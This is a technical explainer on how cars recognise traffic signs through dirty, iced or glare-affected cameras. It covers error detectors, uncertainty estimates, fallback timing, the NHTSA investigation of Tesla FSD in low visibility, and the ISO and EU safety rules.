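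A roadside transmitter could send the speed limit directly to the car, regardless of the state of its camera lens. However, *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*, an industry guideline by van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025), lists roadworks speed limits sent by radio among the points that EU rules do not define well enough. Since January 2025, EU rules have required official speed-limit data to be accessible to map and traffic services, which should help keep maps current.

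Cars can also update the map for each other. In *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026) simulated a fleet of cars reporting the signs their cameras saw along 1.2 km of road with 33 signs. Each simulated camera missed about 10% of signs and misidentified about 5% of those it found. The software grouped reports of the same type of sign that were close together, then estimated the sign's position.

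The resulting map's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 0.75 with five vehicles to about 0.95 with more than 25. The team concludes that about 30 journeys are enough. That many could take less than an hour to collect on a busy road, but would take ten days on a country road with three contributing cars a day.

A map of this kind lets a car with a damaged camera benefit from other cars' working cameras. But the simulation removed signs at random for each vehicle, whereas snow can hide a sign from every passing car. All the cars then miss the same sign, so 30 reports are little more useful than one.

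### Accuracy in production cars

In 2026, the British organisation Thatcham Research drove three production cars for more than 4,500 miles. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports how often they displayed the right limit, measured both by distance and at the points where the limit changed:

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
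| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

A car can score well on accuracy by distance and still be wrong after every change of speed limit. If the limit changes every 5 km and the car always displays the old one for another 100 m, it is right for 98% of the distance. The Tesla had particular trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer. The BMW made the fewest errors, but they were larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph.

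The published results do not separate camera errors from map errors or include the cars' performance with dirty or damaged lenses. They therefore do not show how well a map makes up for a camera fault in a production car.

All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, such as 15 and 100 mph. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, Awan (2026) reports that a Thatcham engineer recommends filtering out such readings, which can cause sudden braking or acceleration if the cruise control uses them. The filter needs only a list of each country's legal limits. It would reject a reading of 100 mph but accept a 30 misread as 60, since 60 is a legal limit. To catch that error, the car needs a second source for the limit on that road.

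## Detecting a degraded image and withholding the answer

A map or a second camera can replace a bad reading only if the vehicle can tell that the reading is bad. One common design adds a detector, a program that checks each image or each answer and blocks the doubtful ones, so that the vehicle gets no answer instead of a wrong one. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, describe the aim as turning erratic wrong outputs into missing outputs, because the rest of the system can easily detect missing ones.

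### Checking the image or checking the answer

A corruption detector runs before the classifier and checks whether an image is too degraded to classify. It is trained on images labelled as clean or corrupted. A misclassification detector checks whether the classifier's answer is likely to be wrong. It usually runs after the classifier, so it can use the classifier's output probabilities as well as the image.

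Detecting corruption and detecting classifier errors can give opposite results on the same image. A slightly blurred stop sign is corrupted but easy to read, so a corruption detector may block a correct answer. A sharp photograph of a sign seen from an odd angle passes the corruption detector even if the classifier misreads it.

Suppose a car takes 10,000 images of signs, 1,000 of them corrupted, and the classifier misreads 1% of the clean images and 20% of the corrupted ones. Without a detector it makes 90 + 200 = 290 errors. A corruption detector that blocks 90% of the corrupted images and 5% of the clean ones lets through 100 corrupted and 8,550 clean images, with about 20 + 86 = 106 errors. The table compares this detector with two perfect ones:

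| | No detector | Realistic corruption detector | Perfect corruption detector | Perfect misclassification detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images answered | 10,000 | 8,650 | 9,000 | 9,710 |
| Availability | 100% | 86.5% | 90% | 97.1% |
| Wrong answers given | 290 | 106 | 90 | 0 |
| Error rate among answers | 2.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Correct answers withheld | 0 | 1,166 | 800 | 0 |

Even a perfect corruption detector would leave the 90 errors on clean images and discard 800 correct answers. The better a classifier copes with faults, the more correct answers are lost, because it would have read more of the corrupted images correctly. After training on faulty images, the best classifier tested in Florence read about 96% of the Italian test images correctly, although 103 of every 104 were corrupted.

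Khokhar and colleagues rate detectors by two ratios:

share of errors caught = errors withheld / all errors

precision = errors withheld / all answers withheld

The realistic detector withholds 1,350 answers, about 184 of which would have been wrong, a precision of 14%. Those 184 are 64% of the errors.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one. The detector pays off if:

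harm of a wrong answer / harm of a missing answer > answers withheld / errors caught

Here the right-hand side is 1,350 / 184, or about 7. If only 1% of the images are corrupted instead of 10%, the same detector withholds 585 answers to catch 23 errors, and the ratio rises to about 25. The error rate then falls only from 1.19% to 1.02%. A detector that is useful in a snowy winter can therefore be a nuisance in summer, when nearly all the images it blocks are good.

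In the example, the detector blocks easy and hard images equally often within each group. A real detector would probably catch the worst images more reliably, which would make the remaining errors somewhat rarer.

### Why a network's own confidence is a weak guide

The simplest misclassification detector needs no extra training and withholds any answer whose probability is below a threshold such as 0.9. This works reasonably well for images that resemble the training set, where doubtful answers tend to have lower probabilities. Corrupted images are harder because the probabilities only compare the known signs with each other.

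Before the last step, the network has a raw score z for each class. It turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all classes j

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If only two classes are plausible and one scores 2 higher than the other, its probability is 0.88. If a disturbance doubles both scores, the difference becomes 4 and the probability rises to 0.98, although the image contains no more evidence about the sign. Many common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that within each region of possible inputs the scores change linearly with the pixel values. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such networks almost always assign high confidence to inputs far from their training data.

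Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained a network on clean signs and found that it was badly overconfident on images with heavy snow. Pixel values have limits, so a photograph can't be arbitrarily far from the training set, but these images seem to be far enough from it to cause overconfidence.

Other signals can supplement the network's confidence. An answer is suspect if a small change to the image changes it. Another signal is the distance from the image to the most similar training images. Khokhar and colleagues (2026) define nine measures and feed a selection of them to another classifier, which decides whether to reject the answer. Several of the measures suit tables of numbers better than images because they treat each input value as independent, while neighbouring pixels are closely related. For images, the team considers the entropy of the probabilities and the agreement with other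 "checker" classifiers more promising.

Checkers have the same weakness as voting. If ice makes the main classifier and the checkers misread a sign in the same way, their agreement looks like confirmation. The paper's image tests used pictures of objects, faces, food and flowers, so they do not show how often this would happen with traffic signs.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers* compares nine ways to build rejection into a system, using general data. Checking the input before classification worked well where the system could tolerate more missing answers. Recovery blocks, in which a backup classifier takes over when a check rejects the first answer, were better for accuracy. With a camera fault, however, the backup would receive the same bad image.

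### What the Florence detectors caught

In *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), the Florence group of Atif, Zoppi and colleagues compared five strategies on two public traffic-sign datasets with injected camera faults. The strategies included data augmentation, noise removal, corruption detectors and misclassification detectors. Both types of detector could discard a large share of the images the classifier would have misread, but they could also discard images it would have read correctly. The team recommends using the detectors alongside the neural network to reduce errors.

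An earlier experiment gives an idea of the price. Atif (2023), in *Robust Recognition of Objects in the Safety Critical Systems*, a doctoral thesis, describes a "camera failure detector" that stands before the classifier and either passes an image on or raises an alert. Despite its name and position, it learned to predict misclassifications:

1. Atif took the Belgian and Italian test images in 104 versions each, one clean and 103 with injected faults.
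2. Classifiers already trained on faulty images labelled every version.
3. Each version was then marked according to whether the classifier had read it correctly. A frosted sign that the classifier could still read counted as acceptable.
4. A simple classifier learned to predict this mark from the image alone, using 60% of the versions. The other 40% served as the test.

The detector used lists of features that AlexNet and ResNet extracted from each image. Atif tried seven types of simple classifier on these lists. Atif left out the German signs because the sign-recognition classifiers trained on faulty images already classified nearly all of them correctly.

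The thesis reports the number of images discarded and the accuracy on the rest. The other figures in this table are approximations derived from these. The Belgian rows use InceptionV3 as the sign classifier and the Italian rows use MobileNetV2, each the most accurate network on its dataset.

| Dataset and detector | Errors caught | Correct answers withheld | Availability | Accuracy of the answers given |
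|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, no detector | 0 of 1,240 | 0 | 100% | 98.81% |
| Belgium, support vector machine | 270 | 40 | 99.70% | 99.07% |
| Belgium, linear discriminant analysis | 660 | 630 | 98.76% | 99.44% |
| Italy, no detector | 0 of 1,840 | 0 | 100% | 96.19% |
| Italy, support vector machine | 430 | 150 | 98.79% | 97.05% |
| Italy, random forest | 670 | 230 | 98.14% | 97.53% |
| Italy, decision tree | 1,010 | 1,000 | 95.82% | 98.22% |

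The support vector machines blocked the fewest images. They were usually right to block an image, but they caught less than a quarter of the errors. The decision tree caught 55% of the Italian errors and blocked one correct answer for every error it caught. That 50% precision is far better than the 14% in the invented example, mainly because the detector learned which images the classifier misclassifies.

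Atif chose the settings with a score called F-AA, which combines accuracy and availability:

F-AA = 2 · accuracy · availability / (accuracy + availability)

F-AA is a poor guide for a safety system because it treats a missing answer as being as bad as a wrong one. MobileNetV2 without a detector has an accuracy of 0.9619 and an availability of 1, so its F-AA is 0.9806. A perfect detector would withhold all the errors and nothing else, which would raise accuracy to 1, lower availability to 0.9619 and leave F-AA unchanged. By this measure, none of the detectors in the thesis was worth adding. For the Italian signs, the best combination scored 0.9791, less than MobileNetV2 alone.

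The availability figures are hard to apply to the road because only one test image in 104 was clean. If a detector wrongly blocked 20% of clean images, availability would fall by just 0.2 percentage points in this test, but by almost 20 points in a car whose camera usually works.

The detectors also trained on the same 103 fault configurations that appeared in the test. The thesis does not say whether all versions of a photograph were kept in the same data split, so a detector may have trained on other versions of its test images. A detector would be needed most for new kinds of cracks or dirt, but these could be harder to recognise.

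### Error estimates that build up over several frames

A detector that outputs only "accept" or "reject" fixes in advance the trade-off between wrong answers and withheld ones. An error estimate such as "this answer has a 2% chance of being wrong" lets the vehicle use a stricter limit for some decisions than for others. The uncertainty wrapper, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, produces such an estimate without using the network's own confidence. Groß and colleagues built one for the same sign sequences they used to test voting, which include rain, darkness, dirt and other disturbances.

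A decision tree first groups images by their conditions, such as the amount of rain or haze. The classifier then labels a separate set of calibration images, and the software counts the classifier's errors in each group. It uses each count to calculate an upper limit on that group's true error rate, at a confidence level of 99.9%. On the road, the software assigns each new answer the limit for its image's group.

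The limit is deliberately cautious. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration images per group. If the classifier read all 200 correctly, the standard calculation would still allow a true error rate of up to 3.4%:

1 − 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 0.034

To guarantee less than 1%, a group with no errors needs about 700 images.

For a sequence of frames, the wrapper has to estimate the chance that the majority vote is wrong. Groß and colleagues gave the decision tree four extra pieces of information: the share of frames that agree with the vote, the number of frames so far, the number of different answers among them, and the total certainty of the frames that agree. They compared this with simpler rules using the Brier score:

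Brier score = average of (u − e)²

Here u is the estimated chance of an error, and e is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. Lower scores are better. The middle column shows what each rule gives for three frames with estimates of 10%, 10% and, most recently, 20%.

| Estimate for the vote | Example | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of the frames' estimates | 20% | 0.0588 |
| Newest frame's estimate | 20% | 0.0498 |
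| Product of the estimates | 0.2% | 0.0490 |
| Lowest of the estimates | 10% | 0.0481 |
| Decision tree with the extra information | Depends on the answers | 0.0356 |

Taking the highest estimate scored worse than always quoting the vote's average error rate of 5.57%, which ignores the images and would score 0.0526. It does err on the safe side, since it rarely understates the risk. Multiplication scored better but was far too confident, as in the voting tests. The decision tree did just as well with only two of the four extra inputs, the share of agreeing frames and their total certainty.

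The tree could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of the answers. For single frames, the lowest error limit it could guarantee was more than twice as high and applied to little more than half as many answers.

If a car used only the answers with the 0.72% guarantee, availability would be 65.9%. Those answers would contain at most 0.47 of the 5.57 percentage points of error, so the car would avoid more than 90% of the errors. It would also discard correct answers amounting to about 29% of all answers, or nearly six for every error avoided.

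Two things could make the guarantee too optimistic. The standard calculation treats calibration images as independent, but these came from 392 filmed approaches, each altered in 28 ways and sampled in ten frames, so they hold much less information than the same number of independent images would. The wrapper also has to measure the conditions it uses for sorting. In the study, software added the disturbances, so their strength was known, but a car would need a rain sensor or another program to estimate it.

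The nine disturbances did not include a cracked lens, so the wrapper might group a photograph taken through one with clear images and give it a very low error estimate. The full design includes a separate check for situations outside the intended use, such as driving in another country, but Groß and colleagues left this check out because all their images were within the intended use.

### An alarm for signs that were never found

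All these detectors need a cropped image of the sign. If ice stops the first step from finding the sign, there is no answer to withhold. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) presents an alarm for this case.

A neural network often responds internally to a sign that it fails to report. Its feature maps record how strongly each part of the image matches learned patterns. A missed sign frequently produces a local response in these maps that is too weak or too unusual for the final step to report as a sign.

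The alarm searches one chosen map for bright spots where the network has reported nothing. For each spot, it collects the strongest response in each of 4,640 map channels. A small classifier, trained on missed signs and harmless bright spots, then decides whether the spot is probably a sign.

Rahman and colleagues found that no single score threshold for reporting a sign suited all weather. At the usual threshold, their network missed 25% of the Belgian signs in normal images, 50% in artificial rain and 60% in artificial fog. Lowering the threshold would be a simpler remedy, but to reduce the misses in rain and fog to about 25%, the network would have had to report every candidate it generated, however unlikely.

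The next table shows the alarm's precision (the share of alarms that were justified) when the team set it to catch 80% of the missed signs that had left a bright spot. One alternative used a classifier's uncertainty about the rejected candidates, and the other used a second network trained to recognise missed signs from the image.

| Belgian test images | Feature-map alarm | Classifier's uncertainty | Second network |
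|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.0% | 28.9% | 49.0% |
| Artificial rain | 89.1% | 12.7% | 40.8% |
| Artificial fog | 76.5% | 9.0% | 26.0% |

In fog, more than nine out of ten alarms based on the classifier's uncertainty were false, which is further evidence that confidence is unreliable on degraded images. The feature-map alarm also worked on German street scenes, although it was trained only on Belgian ones. Its precision on the German scenes was 90.8% in normal images, 83.0% in rain and 79.3% in fog.

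At these rates, the network misses 600 of 1,000 signs in fog. The alarm adds about 150 false alarms and finds fewer than 480 of the missed signs, because the 80% rate excludes those that leave no bright spot. Mud that hides a sign completely would leave no bright spot. The sign-finding network is also old and missed a quarter of the signs even in good conditions, and a modern network may leave different traces.

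### When a missing answer is the hazard

Khokhar and colleagues argue that sign recognition can usually afford an occasional rejection, as long as the correct answer arrives early enough for the vehicle to react. With a stop sign, that leaves little time. A car travelling at speed v that has to stop within a distance d needs a deceleration of:

a = v² / (2d)

At 50 km/h, a car that reads the sign from 40 m away can stop by braking gently at 2.4 m/s². If the detector withholds every answer until the car is 20 m away, the car must brake hard, at 4.8 m/s². At 12 m it must brake at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road and beyond it on a wet one. If no answer ever arrives, the car drives through the junction, as it would have after misreading the sign.

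A lasting fault can cause such a long gap, but a passing one rarely does, because a car takes dozens of frames as it approaches a sign. Suppose the detector blocks 90% of corrupted images and the car takes ten frames of a sign through a dirty lens. If the detector's decisions were independent from frame to frame, it would block all ten frames for 35% of such signs. But the dirt looks much the same in every frame, so the decisions will tend to repeat, and the figure could approach 90%.

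A withheld answer may go unnoticed. Khokhar and colleagues mention railway systems whose parts exchange messages in regular cycles, so several missing messages in a row reveal a malfunction. But traffic signs don't appear at regular intervals, so if the software simply deletes a doubtful reading, the speed controller receives the same input as on a road without signs. The detector therefore has to report that it has withheld a reading, and where, before anything else in the car can respond.

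Passing on the classifier's probabilities for each sign also helps when the system withholds an answer. If the classifier assigns 0.55 to "give way" and 0.40 to "stop", a threshold of 0.9 would block the answer, even though 95% of the probability is on signs that call for slowing down. A misclassification detector can reject the exact reading and still forward these probabilities, but a corruption detector that blocks the image before classification cannot, because the classifier never produces them.

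## Warnings, fallback and safety rules for an impaired camera

When a detector withholds a reading, the car still has to obey speed limits and stop signs. Its fallback is what it does when it can no longer rely on sign recognition. Fallbacks range from wiping the glass to stopping the car, and some take much longer than others.

### From wiping the glass to stopping the car

The simplest fallback is to restore the view. A footnote in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla, gives examples of conditions a car may be able to clear by itself, such as rain with wipers, darkness with headlights, and light shining into the camera with exposure compensation. Exposure compensation keeps a sign from turning white in the image but does not remove the stray light that lowers its contrast. A heater can melt ice and dry condensation, but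 no device on the car can clear fog.

The times in this table are round assumptions for a car at 90 km/h, chosen to show the scale:

| Response | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a stored speed limit | 0.1 s | 2.5 m |
| One stroke of the wiper | 1 s | 25 m |
| An attentive driver taking over | 3 s | 75 m |
| Washing the lens | 5 s | 125 m |
| Slowing to 50 km/h at 2 m/s² | 5.6 s | 108 m |
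| Stopping at 4 m/s² | 6.3 s | 78 m |
| Melting ice with a heater | 3 min | 4.5 km |

At this speed, a sign that is readable from 40 m to 8 m away stays in view for only 1.3 seconds. One wiper stroke might clear the glass in time, but washing or heating will not. Cleaning therefore mostly helps with later signs, and the car needs another way to deal with the one it is passing.

It can keep using the last limit it read, which is reasonable for a short distance. If limits change at random, on average every L kilometres, the chance that the held limit is out of date after x kilometres is:

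1 − exp(−x / L)

If the speed limit changes every 5 km on average, the chance that it has changed since the last reading is 18% after 1 km and 59% after the 4.5 km that the heater needs. The software should store the age of each reading with the reading. Otherwise the vehicle could treat an old limit as current, as it could with a frozen image.

A map limit does not age in this way, though it can be wrong for other reasons. A cautious controller could use the lower of the two values. If the held limit is 100 and the map has 80, the car drives at 80. This rule fails at roadworks if neither source has the temporary limit of 60, and it can make the car annoyingly slow when the map is out of date. Holding the last reading is also useless for stop and give-way signs, because the previous sign does not indicate what is at the next junction. Only another camera, a person or a map that stores those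 signs can help there.

Slowing down gives the camera more time to read a sign. At 50 km/h the same sign is in view for 2.3 seconds, and motion blur shrinks in proportion to speed. This helps somewhat with light dirt or rain, but not when the window is fully iced over.

The system must also identify the type of fault. If it misclassifies a cracked lens as rain, it will keep wiping to no effect. Possenti and colleagues note that most fault-diagnosis models are trained on data heavily biased towards bad weather, with few examples of hardware and software faults. A practical design can partly avoid this problem by trying the quick remedy, checking the image again and treating the fault as lasting if the image has not improved.

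### With and without an attentive driver

If the car only displays speed limits, an impaired camera is a small problem for a driver who is watching the road. The car can replace the speed limit with a short message, and the driver can read the signs directly. The problem is harder to handle when the car steers and brakes itself while a person supervises, because that person has to learn that something is wrong and then act.

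A warning is early enough only if:

time to detect the fault + time to issue the alert + driver's reaction time + time to brake or steer < time to the hazard

Suppose a car at 90 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle hidden in dust 150 m ahead. A driver who needs three seconds to react travels 75 m before braking, and braking hard at 6 m/s² takes another 52 m. That leaves 23 m, so the car has 0.9 seconds to detect that its cameras are impaired and alert the driver in time to avoid a collision.

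The three seconds are meant for an attentive driver. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, a Digital Trends overview of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, describes automation complacency, the tendency to become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving smoothly. Many cars monitor the driver for this reason, sometimes with another camera. The overview reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, the vision-based monitoring does not activate when the cabin camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore impair the car's view of the road and, if the driver puts on sunglasses, its monitoring of the driver as well.

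Rules for cars whose driver may look away allow much more time. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car must wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins an emergency stop, except after a severe failure. Its deceleration should normally not exceed 4 m/s². From 90 km/h, the car covers 250 m during the wait and another 78 m while braking at that limit. It must drive those 328 m safely with whatever sensors still work, so a ten-second warning is possible only if the impaired camera was not the car's only means of sensing the road.

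If nobody on board can take over, the car has to reach a safe state by itself. This state is called a minimal risk condition, and it usually means stopping somewhere out of the traffic. The car must see the road edge to find such a place, and stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. If the car has lost only its ability to read signs, it is probably safer to continue slowly, using the speed limits stored in its map, to a place where someone can clean the lens than to stop at once. Those speed limits don't help if the car can no longer detect vehicles and pedestrians either.

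### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detector

The best-documented case of late warnings on public roads involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. Its degradation detection system is supposed to alert the driver when camera visibility is too poor.

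NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the use of Tesla FSD in fog or sun glare on 17 October 2024, after four crash reports. CarComplaints' *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, and that the other three crashes involved Model 3 cars, with one alleged injury. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the count had reached nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

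NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the engineering analysis, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of the same kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

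Tesla introduced the detector when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This doesn't mean it would have prevented those three, and it implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA closed the first phase, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

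The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. A rate would also require the distance driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust, and a comparison with human drivers in the same conditions. NHTSA has since requested monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility.

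The July 2026 letter contains 24 requests, many of them about the timing and accuracy of the detector. NHTSA wants to know:

- how long the system takes from the moment an obscuring condition comes into view until it recognises the problem, until it alerts the driver and until it disengages
- how many true and false alarms two versions of the detector produced, and at what threshold
- whether changes made since April 2023 to reduce false braking caused more real problems to go undetected
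- why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime

Outsiders cannot judge how Tesla balanced false alarms against late ones, because the detector's figures are not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's earlier responses is entirely confidential.

NHTSA also named 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The agency is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the cameras were impaired or that they had to intervene. When the investigation opened, Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla says the system cannot drive itself and drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. This makes the driver responsible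 for the driving, but it does not help a driver who can see the road well enough and has no way of knowing that the cameras are impaired.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those for crash data and changes to the system (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). An engineering analysis normally ends with NHTSA either closing the case or pressing for a recall. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline shows neither, and its latest entry for this case is the March upgrade.

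A recall would most likely mean another software update, which, according to the same overview, may not solve the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars to strengthen the safeguards of Autopilot, its older assistance system, but NHTSA later found crashes involving cars that already had the new software.

The documents on these nine low-visibility crashes describe vehicles that the system failed to detect or track. They contain no finding that FSD misread a traffic sign because of glare or dust. A letter published by Senator Markey's office cites the investigation as an example of FSD misinterpreting "basic traffic infrastructure" in low visibility, which goes further than NHTSA's findings. The case is relevant to sign recognition because a detector in production cars warned too late in ordinary conditions.

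Other cases do involve signs, but so far none has a link to impaired cameras. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) is part of a separate investigation of how FSD detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. The agency is still assessing the petition, which mentions no camera fault. A car that drives past a stop sign may still have read it correctly. KQED reports that Tesla once had to recall FSD because it had programmed the software to roll through stop signs at low speed.

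### The dispute over cameras alone

Musk defends Tesla's use of only cameras with two arguments, both quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough. He also says that once Tesla's cameras had become good enough, radar made the combined signal noisier, so the company switched it off.

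People drive by sight, which shows that it is possible, but not that a particular camera sees as well as an eye. A driver can also lower the sun visor, move their head to look past a smear on the glass, and slow down when the view is poor. As Jalopnik points out, the comparison also doesn't explain why a car should not do better than a person. Jalopnik adds that fog, glare and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. This is true of radar but overstated for lidar, because fog and rain scatter its laser light.

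The argument about noise is more interesting, because a second sensor really can make things worse. Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to a vehicle, with independent errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂. If the software weights each estimate by 1/σ², the combined error is:

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The combined error from this formula is always smaller than either sensor's error alone. With errors of 1 m for the camera and 2 m for the radar, it is 0.89 m. If the software simply averages the two estimates, the error is 1.12 m, which is worse than using the camera alone. So the noise argument is about how well Tesla could weight its radar, or filter out its false echoes, which this formula leaves out.

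If glare raises the camera's error to 10 m, the combined error is just under 2 m with weights correctly recalculated for the glare, but 8 m with the old weights, which rely mostly on the camera. Radar would therefore have helped most in the conditions NHTSA is investigating, but only if the car had detected that its camera was impaired.

Musk has partly conceded this, writing to the editor of Electrek, a news site often critical of Tesla, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that he justified the decision by saying no such radar existed at the time. The editor replied that it did. According to the article, Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. "Radar Saves Us" is an internal Tesla document that NHTSA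 considers relevant to the company's understanding of its camera-only system. Electrek expects it to show that Tesla knew radar was safer, but the title alone is weak evidence of that, and the document's contents are not public.

Tesla has also tried to improve the cameras themselves. In April 2025 it announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare, and NHTSA has asked for the tests behind it. Most competitors add other sensors instead. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's report *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on a Waymo robotaxi.

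The dispute over radar matters less for reading signs, because radar cannot read the number on a speed-limit sign. A Tesla with radar would be just as unable to read one through an iced window, but it could still keep its distance from the vehicle ahead while it slowed down.

### What the ISO standards ask of a perception component

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for malfunctioning electronics in cars, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in the situation, and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D brings the strictest requirements. If a misread speed limit could cause a fatal crash in a common driving situation, the level is B when nearly every driver would notice and correct the speed, but D when nobody can intervene. The same camera and classifier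 can therefore need much stricter development in a driverless car than in one with an attentive driver.

The engineers then define a safe state and the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car must detect the fault and reach the safe state, or an interim one, within that interval. A check that needs ten frames takes 0.4 seconds at 25 frames a second. At one frame a second, which Atif and colleagues considered typical for sign recognition, the same check takes ten seconds, which is too long for many hazards.

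The standard also sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. At level D, safety mechanisms should leave no more than 1% of the relevant failure rate able to cause the hazard directly, and the remaining probability should be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. These targets apply to faults such as a dead sensor row or a broken data link, but not to a network that misreads a frosted sign while all its hardware works.

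ISO 21448 requires developers to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or wet snow on the lens, and find out which system weaknesses these conditions expose. They then improve the system or restrict its use, test it in the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have set and justified. This work continues after sale because some conditions only turn up on the road.

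Neither standard gives much detail on how to develop a learned component. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, adds this for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers of a sign classifier must translate the vehicle's safety goals into requirements for the network and its data. They must also show why the training and test images represent the intended conditions, analyse the remaining errors, and monitor the network in use. They present all this in an assurance argument. If the dataset had no frosted signs, they would have to fill that gap or justify it, even if the classifier scored well in testing.

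None of the three documents sets a minimum accuracy for reading traffic signs. Each manufacturer has to derive the minimum from the hazard, and two manufacturers can arrive at different figures.

### EU rules and Euro NCAP tests

EU law sets a figure for a much less demanding function, intelligent speed assistance. Every new car sold in the EU since July 2024 must have this system, which displays the speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it with a sound, vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal or a reduction in speed. The driver can override the system or switch it off, but it comes back on at the next start.

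To gain approval, the system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive. Measuring by distance is lenient. The MG ZS in Thatcham Research's tests would have met the 90% threshold despite being wrong at about a quarter of the speed-limit changes. The drive also takes place with a working camera, so it does not measure how a dirty windscreen affects accuracy.

EU rules require a warning to the driver when the system has failed. Partial impairment is harder to handle, because if the software does not detect a film of dirt on the camera, the car gives no warning and keeps displaying speed limits. This is more acceptable under the EU rules than it would be in a driverless car, because a person is still in charge of the speed.

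Euro NCAP, the European consumer-testing organisation, awards points instead of granting approval. In its speed-assistance rating, cars earn points for showing the speed limit, warning drivers and helping them keep to the limit, and can earn more for handling conditional limits, such as those that apply only in rain or at certain times. Its separate grading of motorway assistance includes the car's response to a system failure such as a blocked sensor. Covering a camera completely tests whether the car can detect a full blockage, which is far easier than detecting gradual loss of focus or a scratch across part of the lens.

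Outside Europe, China published its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving in July 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. According to Digital Trends, the standard sets performance requirements for responding to hazards, covers interaction with the driver and calls for confirmatory tests by independent organisations.

### Laboratory accuracy in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Accuracy on corrupted images can support several steps of that argument. A laboratory test can check whether the classifier meets a requirement such as reading 98% of signs at a given level of blur. Such tests can also find the severity at which accuracy drops sharply, so that engineers know when the detector has to respond, and can show whether a new version of the software performs worse with ice than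 the old one.

They cannot supply the overall risk. Suppose the safety case allows one dangerous misreading per 100,000 signs. Even with no errors at all, showing this with 95% confidence takes about:

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 independent signs

The German test set contains 419 signs, and corrupted copies of its images add no new ones. The safety case also needs evidence on how often each fault occurs, whether the car finds the sign at all, how often the detector catches the error, and whether the fallback works in the time remaining.

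The Florence figures are not enough even for the narrower purpose, because they cover merged sign categories and the best of several networks. A manufacturer would have to repeat the tests with its own camera and classifier and the full set of signs, then compare a sample of the injected faults with real ones.

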